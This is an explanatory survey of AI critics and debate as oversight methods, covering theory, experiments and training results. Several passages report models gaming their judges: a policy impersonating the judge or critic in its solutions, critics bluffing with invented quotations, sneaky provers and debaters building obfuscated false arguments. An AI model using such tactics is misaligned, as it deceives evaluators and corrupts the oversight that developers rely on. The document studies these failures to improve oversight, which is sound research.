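Later critics have better ways to test their objections. In *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) describe OpenAI's successor to CriticGPT. They say CriticGPT was unsuitable for practical deployment. The new reviewer can read the whole codebase and run code. When the team gave GPT-5 these abilities, it caught more critical issues and raised fewer false alarms, and dedicated training improved it further.

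*DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) trained a model to find errors in mathematical proofs and added a second check on whether the reported errors were real, which greatly reduced the number of invented ones. It later improved the error-finding model without human annotation by using more computation on proofs that were hard to check. *RefCritic* (2025) rewards a critic for judging a solution correctly and for writing a critique that helps the policy improve it. The second reward is harder to earn with a critique that merely sounds convincing.

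*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested weaker AI judges on stronger models' answers to visual logic puzzles and contest programming problems, where CriticGPT had failed to help. In the comparison condition, the judge heard only the answering model defend its own answer. Adding a critic lowered judges' acceptance rate for wrong answers by 7.3 to 10.0 percentage points in three of five model pairings, and barely changed how often they rejected right ones. Most of the benefit remained when the critic gave a single objection and nobody replied.

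The critic made no difference in the other two pairings. In both, it was no better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge tended to summarise the critic's objections without checking them. Five pairings are too few to establish a general rule. The judges were also models, so human evaluators may respond differently.

### Missed flaws and invented flaws

A critic can catch more flaws by making more comments. McAleese and colleagues could adjust how many comments CriticGPT made without retraining it. They generated many candidate critiques and chose the one with the highest sum of its reward-model score and a bonus for each comment. With a larger bonus, the chosen critiques caught more bugs but also contained more false alarms.

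In the invented example below, a policy produces 100 outputs, 20 of them flawed. The evaluator rejects every output that the critic flags and accepts the rest.

| | Cautious setting | Aggressive setting |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed outputs flagged, out of 20 | 10 | 18 |
| Sound outputs flagged, out of 80 | 2 | 24 |
| Share of flags that are right | 83% | 43% |
| Flawed outputs accepted | 10 | 2 |
| Sound outputs accepted | 78 | 56 |
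| Share of accepted outputs that are flawed | 11% | 3% |

In the approval formula, the cautious setting gives $p = 0.975$ and $f = 0.50$, while the aggressive setting gives $p = 0.70$ and $f = 0.10$. The policy's incentive to replace a wrong answer with a right one is $p - f$, which is 0.475 under the cautious setting and 0.60 under the aggressive one. So the aggressive setting gives the policy a stronger incentive to be right, even though most of the critic's flags under that setting are wrong.

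The difference matters more when the policy is weak. If 80 of the 100 outputs were flawed and the critic's error rates stayed the same, flawed work would make up 67% of accepted outputs under the cautious setting and 36% under the aggressive one. *OS-Themis* (2026), which develops critics for agents that operate graphical interfaces, likewise finds that reducing false positives helps most early in training or on hard tasks.

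When the evaluator accepts flawed work, training pushes the policy towards the flaw. Rejecting sound work gives the policy fewer examples of success, so it learns more slowly and less steadily. Elasky and colleagues consider accepting flawed work the worse error, because rejecting sound work only withholds reward from good answers.

Tolerating a critic's false alarms is reasonable if they are random. But a critic might repeatedly flag missing error handling for inputs that can't occur, and a policy that adds the useless code would earn more reward. Trębacz and colleagues warn that a model trained too hard to satisfy an automated checker may become overly cautious or produce stylised code that frustrates users.

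A human evaluator can reduce these errors by checking the flags. If they dismissed three-quarters of the aggressive critic's false alarms and confirmed all the real flaws, they would reject only 6 sound outputs, and $p$ would rise from 0.70 to 0.925. But they would have to check 42 flagged outputs, compared with 12 under the cautious setting. Trębacz and colleagues express the value of a comment as

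$$P(\text{correct}) \times C_{\text{saved}} - C_{\text{verification}} - P(\text{incorrect}) \times C_{\text{false alarm}}$$

where each $C$ is a cost. Suppose that catching a real flaw saves an hour, checking a comment takes ten minutes, and a false alarm wastes another fifteen. With one comment per flagged output, the cautious critic's comments save an average of 37.5 minutes each. Switching to the aggressive setting adds 30 comments, of which only 8 are right, and each of these costs five minutes more than it saves on average.

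OpenAI's reviewer for human developers makes fewer, more reliable comments, while the automated checks OpenAI uses in training try to catch as many mistakes as possible. A critic for human raters falls somewhere between, because checking its comments takes the rater's time, but any flaw the rater misses affects the reward. McAleese and colleagues did not know which balance would be best for RLHF and considered it too expensive to find out, because each setting would require a separate round of data collection and training.

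### When nobody can prove a flaw

An evaluator can test a critic's claim about a file path but has no equivalent way to test the complaint that a story's ending is sentimental. Even for summaries, labellers in Saunders and colleagues' study agreed only about 75% of the time on which of two critiques was better. The researchers note that more subjective tasks may have no answer that everyone considers free of flaws. They still considered critics useful, because each evaluator can pick out the objections they care about from a list of possible ones.

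Some researchers judge AI critiques against human opinions instead of a factual answer key. In *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (2026), three annotators independently assessed pairs of texts, including essays, film reviews and fiction. An AI model combined their comments into a checklist, removing vague remarks and resolving conflicts. Another model then scored AI critiques by how well they matched the checklist. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) similarly rewards critics for matching the main points of human critiques.

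Judging a critic against annotators' comments discourages it from inventing complaints that no reader would share. But it gives no credit for a good point that all the annotators missed, which is what an assistant should supply. Annotators' comments may also conflict because their tastes differ, in which case resolving the conflict discards information about what readers want.

A critique of subjective work can also influence the verdict even when it contains no mistakes. *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026) reports a feasibility study suggesting that detailed AI critiques cover a wide range of evidence but affect which issues human supervisors notice. If a critic lists six problems with an essay's structure and none with its originality, the evaluator may give structure too much weight, even if all six comments are fair.

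### What laboratories have reported

In *Finding GPT‑4’s mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024), OpenAI wrote that it was beginning to integrate critic models like CriticGPT into its RLHF labelling process.

OpenAI's newer critic, reported in 2025, writes comments for software developers deciding what to do with their code, rather than for people rating outputs to train a policy. It reviews every proposed code change in the company's internal repositories, and by October 2025 it was handling more than 100,000 external changes a day. Trębacz suggested that the developers' reactions could provide an extra training signal, but presented this only as an opportunity.

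Developers changed their code after 52.7% of the critic's comments, and more than 80% of reactions were positive. This suggests that the comments are useful but doesn't measure how many flaws the critic missed. The critic also shares an underlying model with OpenAI's code generator, so both may overlook the same flaws.

Google DeepMind has studied AI critics that help human raters, under the name "rater assistance". Jain and colleagues tested an AI fact-checking assistant with participants recruited online, but their paper does not report routine use in training Gemini. Bridgers, Jain and colleagues argue that human input will remain necessary because people are the source of information about human values, even when that information is hard to elicit. *Gemini 2.5* (2025), Google's technical report on that model family, describes using the model itself to help with quality control during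 post-training, a broader practice that need not involve showing critiques to raters.

In *Self-Generated Critiques Boost Reward Modeling for Language Models*, Yu, Chen and colleagues at Meta (2025) had a reward model write critiques before scoring, which improved its accuracy by 3.7% to 7.3%. This saves human attention, but no person checks whether a critique is false before it affects the reward.

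Companies may be showing AI critiques to their raters without disclosing it. The book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes the collection of preference data as one of the most opaque parts of the process. It adds that, as of 2026, no open model has come with both its full human preference data and an account of how the developers collected it.

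## Debate: two models argue before a judge

When a model critic works alone, no one answers its objections, so an evaluator who cannot check them has little reason to doubt them. Debate lets an opposing model reply. In the version that Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, two models receive the same question and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements up to a fixed limit, and a human judge reads the exchange and decides which model won. The judge might be told to choose the model that said the most useful true thing.

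The game is zero-sum, so whatever one model gains, the other loses. The same model can play both sides during training, which keeps the two sides equally strong. After training, developers can skip the debate and use the model's answer.

Each model chooses which answer to defend, so neither is assigned a wrong one, and both may choose the same answer. Irving and colleagues considered rewarding both models when both seemed honest, but thought this would make matters worse. Nobody can define honesty precisely enough to reward it directly, so the models could earn the reward by agreeing on consistent lies.

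A debate can be short because a model loses as soon as its opponent refutes one of its points, even if its other points stand. In the researchers' example, a user asks where to go on holiday, and one model proposes Alaska and the other Bali. The first objects that the user's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. Neither lists every relevant fact about beaches and temperatures. If the first model had switched its proposal to Hawaii, it should have lost, because Bali was already a good enough answer to Alaska. The debate follows one path through a huge tree of possible arguments. If both models chose their best moves, the result on that path is evidence about the whole tree, much as one game of Go lets an amateur guess which of two professionals is stronger.

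The proposal assumes that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. If that is true, a false answer gives the opponent something to attack, and the model gets more reward for answering correctly. In the approval formula, the opponent's replies keep the false positive rate $f$ low. Irving and colleagues say that only experiments can show whether the assumption holds in a particular setting.

### From a 300-page contract to one line

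Suppose a city wants to know whether it can end a 300-page waste-collection contract this year without paying a penalty, and the judge has ten minutes to decide. Model A answers yes, because clause 14 lets the city leave with six months' notice. Model B answers no, because clause 14.3 suspends that right for the first five years and the contract is in its third. Model A replies that an amendment in Schedule 9 deleted clause 14.3. Model B replies that the amendment deleted it only for the recycling service, and cites page 271, line 8. The judge reads that line, and if it limits the amendment to recycling, model B wins.

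The judge has read one line and trusted the models on the rest, including the age of the contract and the wording of clause 14. This is reasonable only because each model would have gained by disputing a false statement by the other. If model B had overlooked the limit on the amendment, the judge might have looked up Schedule 9, found that it did delete clause 14.3, and rewarded the wrong answer.

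Irving and colleagues consider a harder case, a proof thousands of pages long in a field the judge has never studied. One model names a lemma as the first mistake, and the dispute narrows to a single logical inference. Having to name the *first* mistake stops the model from rejecting one statement after another. The judge may not know what the words in the inference mean, but can still check whether the conclusion follows. The researchers expected this example to leave readers uneasy, since nobody knew whether people could make this check reliably.

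### What a limited judge can decide in theory

The theoretical case for debate comes from computational complexity theory, which classifies problems by the time or memory needed to solve them. Irving and colleagues replaced the human judge with an algorithm $H$ that runs in polynomial time, meaning its number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length.

On its own, such a judge can solve the problems in a class called P. If one model proposes a solution and the judge only checks it, the judge can handle the class NP, which includes the round-trip problem described earlier. In a debate, the judge's verdict on a question $q$ depends on

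$$\exists x_1\, \forall x_2\, \exists x_3 \cdots\; H(q, x_1, x_2, x_3, \ldots)$$

In words, model A has an opening statement $x_1$ such that, whatever model B replies, A has a further statement, and so on, until the judge $H$ accepts A's answer. If the number of statements can grow polynomially with the length of the question, optimal play lets the judge decide any question in PSPACE. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, even if solving them takes exponential time.

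Counting prime numbers shows how debate works. There are 172 primes below 1,024. Suppose model A claims there are 173. It must then say how many lie in each half of the range. The true counts are 97 and 75, so at least one of its figures must be wrong, and model B points to that half. Model A then divides that half in the same way, and after ten divisions a single number remains. Model A might now be claiming that 1,023 is prime, which the judge can refute by dividing it by three. For numbers up to $2^{1000}$, the same debate takes 1,000 divisions, although nobody could check all the numbers.

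The theorem assumes that both debaters have unlimited computing power. Model B must know the correct count for every range, and no known method could calculate these counts for numbers up to $2^{1000}$. The theorem also assumes that the judge never makes a mistake, but people bring prior beliefs to an argument and may lose track of a long one.

Some reasoning doesn't break down into steps that a judge can check. An expert may weigh many pieces of weak evidence, or use a concept that the judge doesn't have. When events are random, checking each step may not reveal a mistake. A model that forecasts an economy month by month could choose a plausible event for every month and still end up with a wildly improbable decade.

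The theorem assumes optimal play, which training might not produce. Irving and colleagues describe a possible cycle in which both models become honest, lose the ability to expose lies because they no longer encounter any, and are then beaten by a version that starts lying again. They present the theorem as an analogy and do not expect practical systems to solve everything in PSPACE.

### Obfuscated arguments

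The assumption of unlimited computing power mattered in experiments with people. In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano describe debates, many about physics problems, in which people argued before human judges. They found remedies for several dishonest tactics. In one such tactic, a debater might use an ambiguous word and later choose whichever meaning was convenient. With AI debaters, the opponent could use what the researchers call cross-examination, and question a copy of the model saved when it made the statement. That copy would have no access to the rest of the debate.

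Researchers studying debate found no remedy for obfuscated arguments, in which a dishonest debater splits a false case into many steps, nearly all of them true. Both debaters know the conclusion is false, but neither can find the faulty step.

A simple example is a very large number that is the product of two primes. A quick test can show that the number isn't prime without revealing its factors. A dishonest debater still claims that it is prime, and argues that it has no factor below some value $X$ and no factor above it. At least one of those claims is false, but to say which, the opponent would have to find a factor, which is far harder than running the test. The opponent can say only that there is a mistake somewhere, and the dishonest debater can say the same about the opponent's proof that the test works.

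Suppose that an argument has 1,000 steps and one is false. A judge who checks 100 steps at random has a 10% chance of finding it. In the other 90% of cases, every step the judge checks is correct and the opponent insists that some step is wrong, which is exactly what the judge would see if the argument were sound.

A debater can build a flawed argument without knowing where the flaw is. In Barnes and Christiano's method, the debater chooses a sub-claim that is probably true if their answer is right and about 50% likely to be true if the answer is wrong, argues that it supports the answer, and repeats the process. If the answer is wrong, about half of these sub-claims are false, but the debater need not know which.

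The prime-number argument might not fool anyone in practice, because it looks so different from an honest proof. The physics arguments were more worrying because honest arguments about the same problems were also long and depended on every part. In one case, the researchers had expanded less than half of the honest argument and already had about 30 claims. The judge often had to be at least 99% confident to side with the honest debater on the smallest claims, a requirement the researchers thought was probably unreasonable.

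Barnes and Christiano attributed the problem to expert knowledge that cannot be broken into steps a layperson can check. A physicist, for example, may be justifiably confident in an answer after solving hundreds of similar problems. They concluded that debate can establish a claim only if the argument for it is short enough for a random search to find a flaw, or robust enough to survive several flaws. Later protocols developed both possibilities.

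### Writing out the whole argument

In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) require model A to write out every step of its argument in a form a person could check. Model B names one step it considers wrong, and the judge checks only that step. Because the steps are all written out, model B can find a flaw by going through them, which takes about as much effort as producing them. The researchers proved that the honest side can always win with a polynomial amount of work, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. In the basic version, the number of human judgements stays the same however long the argument is.

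Another version allows for disagreement between people. In the researchers' example, model A reviews studies of whether caffeine helps college students learn, and leaves out one study because of a methodological flaw. It must estimate what share of people would agree that the flaw exists, say 75%. If model B disputes the decision, human raters examine that study, and model A wins if about 75% of them agree that the flaw exists. This version saves human effort only if small errors in the estimates have little effect on the final result.

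The obvious drawback is the length of the written argument. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024) points out that a model's own reasoning may be short while the version a person could check is too long for any model to produce. Splitting the problem into parts and examining only some of them would avoid this, but that is what made obfuscated arguments possible.

### Estimating where the error might be

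Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, keep the splitting but no longer ask the opponent to find the error. One model, the prover, divides its claim into sub-claims. The other, the estimator, says how likely each sub-claim is to be true. The prover then chooses a sub-claim and says whether the estimate is too high or too low. The models repeat this with smaller and smaller claims until a person can judge one directly. The prover's reward in that last round is

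$$d\,(v - \hat{p})$$

where $\hat{p}$ is the estimate and $v$ is 1 if the person finds the claim true and 0 otherwise. The value of $d$ is 1 if the prover called the estimate too low and −1 if it called it too high.

Suppose an argument depends on ten sub-claims, exactly one of which is false, and neither model knows which. The estimator gives each a 90% chance of being true. If the prover picks one at random and says the estimate is too low, it gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 the other time, so on average it gains nothing. The estimator can also reject the main claim without contradicting itself, because it expects one of the ten sub-claims to be false.

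If all ten sub-claims are true, however, the estimator can give the same ten estimates and reject a correct claim, and the prover gains only 0.1 for exposing the error. The protocol therefore works only for stable arguments. An argument is $\rho$-stable if, whenever each sub-claim has at most a probability $\varepsilon$ of being wrong, the conclusion changes with probability at most $\rho\varepsilon$. An argument that needs all ten sub-claims has $\rho = 10$, and one that needs 1,000 has $\rho = 1{,}000$.

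Arguments from accumulated evidence do better. Suppose two-thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works. A quarter of those favourable studies would have to be wrong to remove the majority. If the errors are spread at random, each favourable study has a 25% chance of being wrong and the conclusion is certain to change, so $\rho = 4$ regardless of the number of studies.

A low $\rho$ also reduces the number of debates needed for training. With twelve sub-claims per round and three rounds, an opponent that chose sub-claims at random would need on the order of $12^3$, or 1,728, debates to hit a single flaw. With $\rho = 4$, the number falls to $4^3$, or 64, ignoring constant factors.

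The estimator can defeat an unstable argument whether or not the argument is correct. This keeps false arguments from winning, but some correct ones lose too. Mathematical proofs are an important example of unstable arguments, since one bad step can ruin a proof. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest having a computer check mathematical sub-claims instead.

An early version of the main theorem contained an error. Three researchers who are now co-authors corrected it by changing the definition of stability, and the July 2026 version includes the new proof. The guarantee has practical limits. It holds on average over many questions, so the judge may be wrong about any particular one. The bound on the estimator's effort rises more than eightfold with each extra sub-claim per round. The proof shows that a good estimator exists, but it constructs one using the true answers, which nobody would have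 in a real application. It is unknown whether ordinary training would find such an estimator.

### How much the judge has to read

Human judges have limited time, so the amount of checking also matters. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) calculated the minimum number of bits (zeros and ones) that a judge must inspect to reach the right verdict.

Their method treats a calculation as a network of simple logical operations. Model A writes down the result of every operation, and model B names one that it considers wrong. The judge reads the label of that operation, its claimed result and its two inputs. For a calculation with $s$ operations, this takes at most

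$$\log_2 s + 3$$

bits. A million operations require about 23 bits and a trillion require 43. The researchers also proved that debates in which the judge reads a number of bits proportional to the logarithm of the input's length can decide essentially all the problems in PSPACE.

The researchers say the judge needs around 20 queries for an input of a million bits. That is close to the minimum for any question whose answer depends on the whole input, though a complicated calculation needs somewhat more. However, the judge is reading bits, not making human judgements in the usual sense, and the theorem assumes that the judge reads every bit correctly. A judge who misread 1% of bits would get 23 in a row right only 79% of the time. The debaters again have unlimited computing power, and the researchers leave open whether debates between real language models would be nearly as efficient.

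### Early tests and the comparison with consultancy

Experiments can measure a judge's accuracy without training any debaters. Irving and colleagues ran the first such test on images of handwritten digits, with a simple image classifier as the judge. When shown six randomly chosen pixels, the judge identified the digit 59.4% of the time. When two search algorithms took turns revealing pixels, one arguing for the right digit and the other for a wrong one, the judge chose correctly 88.9% of the time. With four pixels, debate raised accuracy from 48.2% to 85.2%.

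The dishonest side had to name its digit in advance. When it could change its answer during the game, the judge's accuracy with six pixels fell to 74.4%. The dishonest side could choose which pixels to show but could not misreport them, which gave the honest side an advantage it wouldn't have in an ordinary argument.

Experiments with language models usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single model, the consultant, argues for one answer. The judge can ask it questions in some versions. In the standard design, researchers assign the answer, so the consultant defends a wrong one about half the time. If judges do better with debate than with consultancy, they have benefited from hearing an opponent and not merely more argument.

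Four groups of experiments between 2022 and 2024 established a pattern. Most used QuALITY, the dataset of questions about long passages.

- **Parrish and colleagues (2022)** tested debates of one and two turns with human debaters and judges. According to Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), who review these experiments in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, the debates did not significantly improve the judges' accuracy. The consultancy comparison dates from the following year.
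- **Michael and colleagues (2023)** gave the debaters a passage that the human judges couldn't see. Debate between skilled people produced more accurate verdicts than consultancy. Debates between copies of GPT-4 brought no such benefit.
- **Khan and colleagues (2024)** also hid the passage, and had stronger language models debate before weaker judges. Debate again beat consultancy, and it helped more when the researchers selected for persuasive debaters.
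- **Kenton and colleagues (2024)** added mathematics, programming, logic and questions about images, with weaker models judging stronger ones. Debate's advantage over consultancy was smaller on these tasks. As Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) summarise the results in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, debate didn't consistently beat a judge answering alone when the judge could see the same information as the debaters.

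### Why hiding the text favours debate

Researchers hid information from judges to give debaters an advantage over them. In 2018, few models were better than people at the tasks in question, so Irving and colleagues suggested using extra information as a substitute for extra ability.

Hiding evidence from the judge, as a substitute for a gap in skill, makes debate look more useful than it is for judges who can already see all the evidence. Suppose a question asks why a character left home and the judge can't see the story. Without help, the judge can only guess. In a debate, the model with the right answer can quote the sentence that explains the departure, and the judge may need no skill beyond reading it. In consultancy, where only one model argues, a model with the wrong answer quotes something misleading and nobody supplies the missing sentence. Debate does better in this comparison because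 it retrieves evidence for the judge.

A judge who has the story can already find the sentence they need, so debate can help only by directing their attention to it or by improving their reasoning. Elasky and colleagues conclude that some of the gains in the earlier experiments came from retrieving evidence rather than from better checking. The hidden-text results are still relevant to an evaluator who sees only an agent's final report, provided that the debaters can show the evidence and can't fake it. They are weak evidence about whether debate would help someone find a subtle bug in a program they can already read.

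Assigning answers to the consultant can also exaggerate the benefit of debate. If half the assigned answers are wrong, a judge who always trusts the consultant scores 50%. If the consultant instead argues for its own answers and solves 74% of problems, the same judge scores 74%. Debate then has to beat a much higher score, and the comparison is closer to ordinary training, where a policy defends the answer it gave.

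### Tests where the judge can see everything

The programming and logic experiment by Elasky and colleagues removed both advantages, because the judge saw the whole problem and the consultant defended its own answer. In the debate condition, the critic could agree with the answer or dispute it.

The table shows how the judge's score changed when debate replaced consultancy. The score is macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong answers, so a judge who accepts every answer scores badly. The last two columns, from a review of correct verdicts, show how often the judge had checked the answer for itself.

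| Answering model and judge | Task | Change in score, points | Judge checked, consultancy | Judge checked, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | +14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | Logic | +15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

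The last two changes were not statistically significant. The gain for the first pair fell to 7.3 points with a simpler judge prompt, so the exact sizes are uncertain. Extra computation doesn't seem to explain the gains, since debate still did better on the programming problems than consultancy with a second consultant added.

Debate helped only where the critic was better than the unaided judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's claims. Neither condition held in the last two pairs.

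Two more obvious explanations don't account for when debate helped. One is that the answering models were better at checking answers than at producing them, but this was true of all of them, including those in the pairs where debate did nothing. The other is the judge's own problem-solving ability. Gemini 3 Flash benefited greatly from debate on the logic puzzles, though it could solve only 12.5% of them itself, while gpt-oss-20B could solve 59% of the programming problems and did not benefit.

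The two conditions always held or failed together, so the experiment can't show whether either would be enough alone. A judge that checked everything might gain little if the critic were no better than the judge. Copying an excellent critic might still help a judge that never checked, though this would be risky if the critic were sometimes dishonest.

Replies added little, so the results support critics more than extended debate. In the three pairs where debate helped, judges reached the same verdict with or without the replies in 94% to 99% of cases. In theory, debate helps largely by narrowing a dispute over many turns, as in the contract and prime-counting examples. These tasks may not have needed that, because a single counterexample proves a program wrong. Replies might also matter more when debaters train against a judge, which Elasky and colleagues did not test.

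There is some evidence that human and AI judges respond to debate differently. In the experiment by Carro and colleagues, debate improved the accuracy of human judges while consultancy did not, but most of the AI judges showed no comparable gain.

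## What models learn when trained against an assisted judge

Most experiments with critics and debate measure how well a judge evaluates a fixed set of outputs. During training, the policy produces more of whatever the judge accepts, so it can earn reward from any error the judge still makes.

Suppose an assisted judge accepts 10% of ordinary wrong answers, but 95% of wrong answers that end by claiming the answer was independently checked. If 1% of the policy's wrong answers end that way before training, the judge's false positive rate is about 11%, and the judge would look reliable in a test. If training raises that share to 90%, the false positive rate rises to 86.5%, even though neither the judge nor the assistant has changed.

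Training the assistant too might help, because a critic could learn to point out that nobody carried out the check. But the critic's reward usually comes from the same judge. If the judge tends to reject right answers when a critic sounds alarmed, the critic learns to sound alarmed. Researchers call exploiting the judge's errors in this way judge hacking, whether the policy or the critic does it.

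### Early training experiments

In *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) trained a Llama model to debate against itself about stories from QuALITY. The judge could see only the passages the debaters quoted. They used a variant of direct preference optimization, which makes a model more likely to produce the better of two responses without a separate reward model.

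In an earlier comparison, the AI judge accepted a lone consultant's answer about 90% of the time, so the team trained a better-calibrated judge. In the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, one of the researchers reports that debate was the only protocol in which judges became significantly more accurate as the debaters improved. However, the debaters had to defend wrong answers half the time, so the experiment measured the judge's verdicts, not whether debate training improves a model's own answers.

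In the same year, Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI studied prover-verifier games using grade-school mathematics. A "helpful" prover earned reward for correct solutions that convinced a small verifier model, and a "sneaky" prover earned reward for incorrect solutions that did. The verifier became harder to fool as the researchers repeatedly retrained it on solutions whose correctness they knew. During this training, people under time pressure got better at checking the helpful prover's solutions and worse at checking the sneaky prover's. The method needs an answer key, so developers can't apply it directly to tasks where nobody knows the right answer.

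### Google DeepMind's debate training experiment

Kenton and colleagues trained a policy in the class of Gemini 2.5 Flash without using the answer key in the reward. The training problems were similar to those in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for strong school students. The judge was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a smaller model that stayed frozen during training. When working alone, the judge solved 66.7% of the held-out problems. The policy's accuracy started slightly below that and soon passed it.

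The policy played two roles with different prompts. Alice wrote a solution ending in a final answer, and Bob wrote a critique of it. Each began with reasoning that was hidden from the opponent and the judge. The judge then voted eight times on whether Alice's final answer was right. Alice's reward was the share of votes in her favor, $r$, and Bob's was $1-r$, so six votes for Alice gave her 0.75 and Bob 0.25. Results from both roles updated the same policy.

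The researchers compared three protocols. In A, the baseline, the judge saw only Alice's solution. AB added Bob's critique, and ABA also let Alice reply. In another run, they rewarded Alice directly for matching the answer key, which gave a rough upper limit on what the three protocols could achieve.

To track the judge's reliability, the researchers compared its verdicts with the answer key and calculated the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which measures how closely the two agree. In the symbols of the approval formula, it equals

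$$(p - f)\,\sqrt{\frac{a(1-a)}{q(1-q)}}$$

Here $a$ is the share of answers that are right, $p$ and $f$ are the judge's acceptance rates for right and wrong answers, and $q$ is its acceptance rate for all answers. A perfect judge scores 1, and a judge whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth scores 0. Plain accuracy would be less informative, because a judge that accepts everything is 70% accurate when 70% of the answers are right.

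The hypothetical example below shows how both kinds of judge hacking affect the MCC when 70 of 100 answers are right. The last column gives the policy's incentive to be right.

| State of the judge | Right answers accepted, of 70 | Wrong answers accepted, of 30 | MCC | $p-f$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 63 | 9 | 0.61 | 0.60 |
| After the policy learns to persuade it | 69 | 24 | 0.33 | 0.19 |
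| After the critic learns to persuade it | 35 | 3 | 0.38 | 0.40 |

In the baseline, Alice's reward kept rising while the judge's MCC fell steadily. Alice's accuracy on held-out problems peaked and then declined. With Bob's critiques, the MCC stayed stable for much longer and Alice's accuracy remained near its peak.

Peak accuracy was 72.6% with the unassisted judge, 74.7% with debate and 77.3% with the answer key. Kenton and colleagues express the improvement as the performance gap recovered, which is the share of the distance between the baseline and the answer key that debate closes:

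$$\frac{74.7 - 72.6}{77.3 - 72.6} = \frac{2.1}{4.7} \approx 45\%$$

That percentage represents a gain of only 2.1 points. The comparison also rests on only three baseline runs, four debate runs and one run with the answer key. The researchers calculated a 99.87% probability that debate had the higher peak, but they acknowledge that this is overconfident because their method treats several attempts at one problem as independent.

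The researchers consider it more important that debate's accuracy lasted. A developer needs an answer key to find the baseline's peak, and without one might train well past it and end up with a much worse model. Debate took longer to reach its peak, partly because only half of each batch trained Alice's solutions and partly because they cut the learning rate to a quarter to keep the two-player training stable.

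Simpler remedies did worse than the baseline. When the judge chose between two solutions, much as human evaluators do in RLHF, the policy hacked the judge faster. When the researchers made Alice write short numbered steps, accuracy peaked lower and eventually fell further.

### What Alice and Bob learned

In the protocol without Bob, Alice learned to insert comments into its solutions that impersonated the judge or Bob. About 90% of solutions contained such comments by 30% of the way through training, and almost all did by 60%. Alice also used authoritative language, skipped steps and declared problems flawed. The judge's written evaluations shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and increasingly repeated Alice's reasoning.

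Tricks like these may spread quickly because they work on almost any problem, while a mathematical skill helps with only some. In a run with a fifth of the training data, Kenton and colleagues found that learning to convince the judge carried over to new problems more easily than learning to solve problems did. They warn that even a few training problems on which the judge can be fooled might therefore have a large effect.

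With Bob present, Alice stopped impersonating anyone, though it still took shortcuts and occasionally declared a problem flawed. Bob mainly learned to point out steps that Alice really had skipped or failed to justify, and to complain about supposed ambiguities in the problem, such as whether the numbers had to be real. The complaints about ambiguity sometimes won a vote or two but rarely a majority.

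Bob, the critic, had instructions to confirm correct solutions and never mislead the judge. It often conceded early in training but rarely did by the end, because conceding earned no reward. A second prompt that asked for the strongest evidence against Alice led to the same behaviour. Training rewards will probably override a prompt that asks a critic to be honest when the two conflict.

Training could also override bad instructions. In another experiment, the researchers told Alice to give wrong answers. It did so clumsily at first, and in one case wrote where the judge could see it that it was supposed to get the answer wrong. Later in training it ignored the instruction and became about as accurate as in the ordinary runs. The researchers call this a relatively mild test and did not try it on a model that had learned its bad behaviour in earlier training.

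The debates stayed useful only because the researchers limited the length of Bob's critiques. In preliminary experiments without a limit, the critiques grew longer and Bob won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured long arguments. Limits of 50, 100 or 150 words, with a penalty for exceeding them, prevented this. At 150 words, Bob was already more aggressive, used bold text and sometimes dominated the debate, but Alice's accuracy did not fall.

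Kenton and colleagues think debate training will probably lead to judge hacking unless developers restrict the debaters. A word limit is a crude restriction because some errors take more than 150 words to explain. A judge that didn't favor critiques for their length would be better, but nobody has shown how to build one that withstands prolonged training.

Bob's ability doesn't seem to have been the main constraint. Bob learned to classify Alice's solutions as right or wrong reasonably well when the researchers trained it with the answer key. It improved only slowly when they instead rewarded it for bringing the judge to the correct verdict. The judge may have given too noisy a signal or changed its verdict too rarely. Saunders and colleagues had found a related gap in 2022, when their models could detect flaws in summaries that the models' critiques failed to convey.

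### Weaker judges and an extra round

To test debate with a judge that can't solve the problems alone, the researchers switched off the judge's private reasoning and limited its response to fewer than fifty words. The weakened judge performed best with ABA, then AB, and worst with Alice alone. Alice's accuracy followed the same order. With ABA, her accuracy nearly matched its level under the standard judge with AB, so the extra round made up for much of the judge's weakness. The extra round had brought no benefit with the standard judge, whose verdicts were already stable.

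Bob mostly bluffed against the weakened judge in AB, inventing quotations from Alice's solution, falsely claiming that Alice had misread the problem, and writing in capital letters. The judge often believed it. In ABA, Alice used its reply to accuse Bob, also in capitals. Yet the judge paid more attention to the mathematics in these debates, and Alice's original solutions improved. An opponent can evidently help a judge even when both sides argue badly, but a developer who wanted honest critiques would have to reward something besides winning.

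### How far the mathematics results extend

Mathematics suits the experiment because researchers can use an answer key to detect hacking that the judge misses. Mathematics also gives the judge something definite to check. A judge of a policy proposal or a research plan may find it much harder to tell a sound argument from a merely persuasive one, and Kenton and colleagues call extending the work to such tasks the most critical open question.

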